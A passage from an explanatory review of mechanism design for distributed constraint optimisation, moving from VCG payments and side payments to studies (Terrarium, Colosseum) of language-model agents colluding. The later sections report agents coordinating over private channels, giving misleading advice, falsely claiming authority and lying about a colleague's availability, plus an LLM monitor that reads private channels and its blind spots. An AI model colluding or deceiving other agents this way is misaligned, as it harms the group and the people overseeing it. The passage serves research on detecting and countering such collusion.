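In the scheduling problems, the charges consumed up to 35 per cent of the total utility, and the loss grew with the size of the problem. Petcu and colleagues suggest that a company could give its employees an artificial currency for paying the charges. The company can create more of it for free, so the loss may matter less than it would with real money. But the proof of honesty assumes that employees value this currency as they would money. If they have more than they can use, the charges will not deter them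 from exaggerating.

### Why not give the money back?

If the bank returned the 3 units from the two-agent example in equal shares, the net costs would be 4.5 and 2.5, the same as with a fair coin. But the agents would then have a new reason to lie. Suppose agent 2 claims that bx costs it 0.5 instead of 2. The group still picks ax or ay, because the reported total at bx is 7.5. But agent 2's lowest possible cost without agent 1 now appears to be 0.5. If the group picks ax, agent 1's charge rises from 3 to 3.5, each agent gets back 1.75, and agent 2's net cost falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Agent 2's net cost falls by the same amount if the group picks ay.

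No other way of sharing out the money solves this in general. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if agents' costs can be anything, a mechanism that always picks the best outcome and always makes honesty the best policy must use payments much like VCG's. Each agent's net cost must equal the lowest total cost, $V$, minus an amount that does not depend on its own report. Call these amounts $h_1$ and $h_2$ for two agents. If no money enters or leaves, the two net costs must add up to $V$:

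$$(V - h_1) + (V - h_2) = V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = h_1 + h_2$$

Since $h_1$ depends only on agent 2's costs and $h_2$ only on agent 1's, a change in agent 2's costs must change $V$ by the same amount whatever agent 1's costs are. The two-agent table shows that this is impossible. Here is the lowest total cost when agent 1's cost at ay is either 6 or 7 and agent 2's cost at ax is either 4 or 5:

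| | Agent 2's cost at ax is 4 | Agent 2's cost at ax is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's cost at ay is 6** | 7 | 7 |
| **Agent 1's cost at ay is 7** | 7 | 8 |

Raising agent 2's cost leaves $V$ unchanged in the first row but increases it by 1 in the second. So at least one of the four cases must leave a surplus or a deficit.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that an efficient mechanism can balance its budget if honesty only has to be the best policy on average, given what agents believe about one another's costs. But some agents may then prefer not to take part. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem is unavoidable even in a sale between one buyer and one seller. If neither knows the other's valuation and either could have the higher one, no voluntary scheme can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more without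 an outside subsidy.

A mechanism can still return part of the money without encouraging agents to misreport if each agent's refund does not depend on its own report. *BB-M-DPOP*, a follow-up to M-DPOP, uses the structure of the network to do this, but may not return all the money. Another approach is to ignore one agent's preferences and give it everyone else's payments, but the group may miss the best outcome.

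Relying on payments to keep agents honest also limits what the group can aim for. Petcu and colleagues cite a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts that payments can make honesty the best policy in general only if the group optimises something like the sum of the agents' utilities, possibly with fixed weights. So a group that wants to protect its worst-off member cannot usually rely on payments, and may have to use information that agents cannot easily falsify. In the download game, for instance, Grubshtein and Meisels had the agents minimise costs that depend only on who is linked to whom, so the users had no private costs to lie about.

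### Agents that pay one another

If agents pay one another directly, no money leaves the group. In the two-agent table, agent 2 could promise agent 1 a payment of 1.5 for playing a. Agent 1 would then prefer a regardless of what agent 2 does, and agent 2's best response is y. That makes ay an equilibrium, with net costs of 4.5 and 2.5. Any payment above 1 and below 2.33 gives agent 1 a reason to stay at ay and leaves both agents better off than in the mixed equilibrium. Stabilising ax would be much harder, because agent 1 would have to pay agent 2 at least 3 to keep it at x, which would raise agent 1's own cost to at least 6.

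| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 5.4 | 3.33 | 8.73 | No reports needed |
| **VCG** | 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| **VCG with equal refunds, if both are honest** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 | No |
| **ay with a side payment of 1.5** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 | Not always |

Misreporting becomes a problem again when the agents negotiate the price. Agent 1 really needs only 1 to stay at a, but it could claim that moving to b would save it 2 and demand at least that much. Agent 2 would still gain by paying 2, but if agent 1 asked for 2.5, agent 2 would do better to refuse, and both would lose the benefit of the deal. The agents also need a way to enforce payment once agent 1 has played a.

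Such payments can stabilise the best outcome in several kinds of game. In a "best-shot" game, as in the download game, one contributor is enough for a whole neighbourhood. *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game* proves that side payments can stabilise the outcome with the highest total payoff in such games. *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games* (2020) proves a similar result for agents that choose which facility to share and can pay their neighbours not to leave.

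For ADCOPs in general, agents can look for suitable payments during local search. In the algorithm from *Local Maxima in ADCOPs via Side Payments*, agents offer to pay their neighbours to choose the values that the paying agents prefer. The version in *Search on Asymmetric DCOPs by Strategic Agents* (2022) adds charges that make honest bidding the best policy. It ends at a local optimum of total welfare and computes the payments that make this outcome a pure equilibrium. In tests, the charges were small compared with the rise in total welfare, and the vast majority of agents ended up better off. The algorithm is compatible with the impossibility results because it does not guarantee a global optimum and its charges take some money from the agents.

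Payments can also do harm. According to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie found games in which every equilibrium is inefficient once players can promise one another payments, because players also use their promises to shift the outcome in their own favour. That paper's own model works as if the players submitted their promises to a mediator who can end the bargaining and enforce the transfers. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) reports more favourable results for people who use learning algorithms to play for them. In a wide range of games, selfish users gain by letting their algorithms pay one another, and this often increases cooperation and total welfare.

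Side payments are also weaker than taxes in games where each player sets true-or-false variables to satisfy a logical goal, as Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues prove in *Tradeoffs between Incentive Mechanisms in Boolean Games*. Either method can still produce a pure equilibrium in these games.

### Agents with a different objective

All these payments deter only agents that want to minimise their own cost plus whatever they pay. In M-DPOP, for instance, an agent could raise another agent's charge, without leaving itself worse off, by exaggerating the harm that the other causes it. Petcu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents do not harm others without a reason.

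Language-model agents may have no costs of their own. Their designers give them a shared objective, but some may pursue a different one. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a testbed for studying such risks. Language models with private data solve DCOPs by posting messages on shared boards, while researchers add attacks such as data theft or false messages. *Colosseum*, by a largely overlapping team, uses this testbed to study collusion, in which a few agents coordinate against the group's objective.

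The *Colosseum* team chose DCOPs because the objective is explicit and they can calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently. They describe a colluding agent as one that maximises

$$(1 - w)\,F_{\text{group}} + w\,F_{\text{coalition}}$$

where $w$ runs from 0 for a fully cooperative agent to 1 for one that ignores the group. The agents do not calculate this themselves. The researchers use prompts to push them towards one end or the other, then compare the prompt with how the agents behave.

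The agents worked on three kinds of task: dividing up software tickets, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings. They first discussed their plans over several rounds and then acted. The researchers used three main measures:

- The group's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the optimum.
- Coalition advantage compares how well the two sides have chosen for themselves. An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. The advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average for those inside.
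- A collusion score from 0 to 5 rates the agents' messages. GPT-5.4 assigned it, and on 36 transcripts it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

Coalition advantage can appear even when no agent is cheating. An agent's own regret is zero when it plays a best response, but cooperative agents often give up their best response for the group's benefit. At ay in the two-agent table, for example, agent 1 could reduce its cost by 1 if it switched actions, while agent 2 could not reduce its cost, which looks like an advantage for agent 2. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing the same task with and without an opportunity to collude.

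### Did the agents' actions match their words?

In its main experiment, *Colosseum* gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all agents used a single public channel. It tested 19 models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two agents had only their ordinary cooperative instructions in one version and were told to maximise their joint reward in the other.

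| Change compared with the public channel alone | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The results do not really support the team's conclusion that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even without being told to. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but it would rise by chance in about half of them if the channel had no effect. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the team's own statistical test detected no change. The collusion score did rise, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71).

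Even the higher score may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one published message, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also let the two agents communicate more, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy in this experiment.

The best evidence of collusion without instructions comes from GPT-4.1-mini. The team ran it on 50 random versions of the task instead of 10, and the coalition's advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But they picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

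The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in collusion score and the change in advantage was −0.24, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them, which the team calls "collusion on paper". Colluding agents running on Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage even when they moved first, although better actions were available. Telling them to deceive and manipulate the others produced a smaller advantage than simply telling them to maximise their joint reward.

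### What makes collusion effective?

In the hospital task, the result depended mainly on who was in the coalition. One agent controlled the supplies that all the hospitals needed. Coalitions that included it usually did well for themselves, while the group's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with honest agents. Someone who watched only the group's total would have missed the coalitions' advantage. When the researchers told these coalitions to do as much damage as possible, even if they harmed themselves, the group's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less effective because they had fewer actions available.

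The team also tested three ways for colluders to influence the others when dividing up tickets: presenting poor choices as helpful advice, claiming to be in charge, and offering favours in return. The team considers misleading advice the most consistently effective, but in its table of average results, misleading advice and false authority each helped the colluders in five of the nine combinations of model and network, and favours helped in three. The tactics differed more clearly when they backfired. Misleading advice did less harm, while the other two sometimes more than doubled the colluders' regret because both colluders went for the same task.

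In the scheduling task, several agents falsely claimed that a colleague was away all week. The others believed the claim more when more agents repeated it, but the number of liars had less effect on the group's total reward. When each liar picked a different victim, the others believed the claims less often, but the total reward fell by more.

Two countermeasures worked well. In the first, a language model read the private channel and reported any coordination to the whole group. This cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini agents that had been told to collude. However, the monitor needs access to every private channel, and it would also flag harmless teamwork because it was told to report any private agreement about who would take which task. The second gave all the agents a reliable record of the victim's calendar. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of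 40 cases without the record and in none with it. Such a record can expose false claims about when someone is free, but not about how much an early meeting would bother them.
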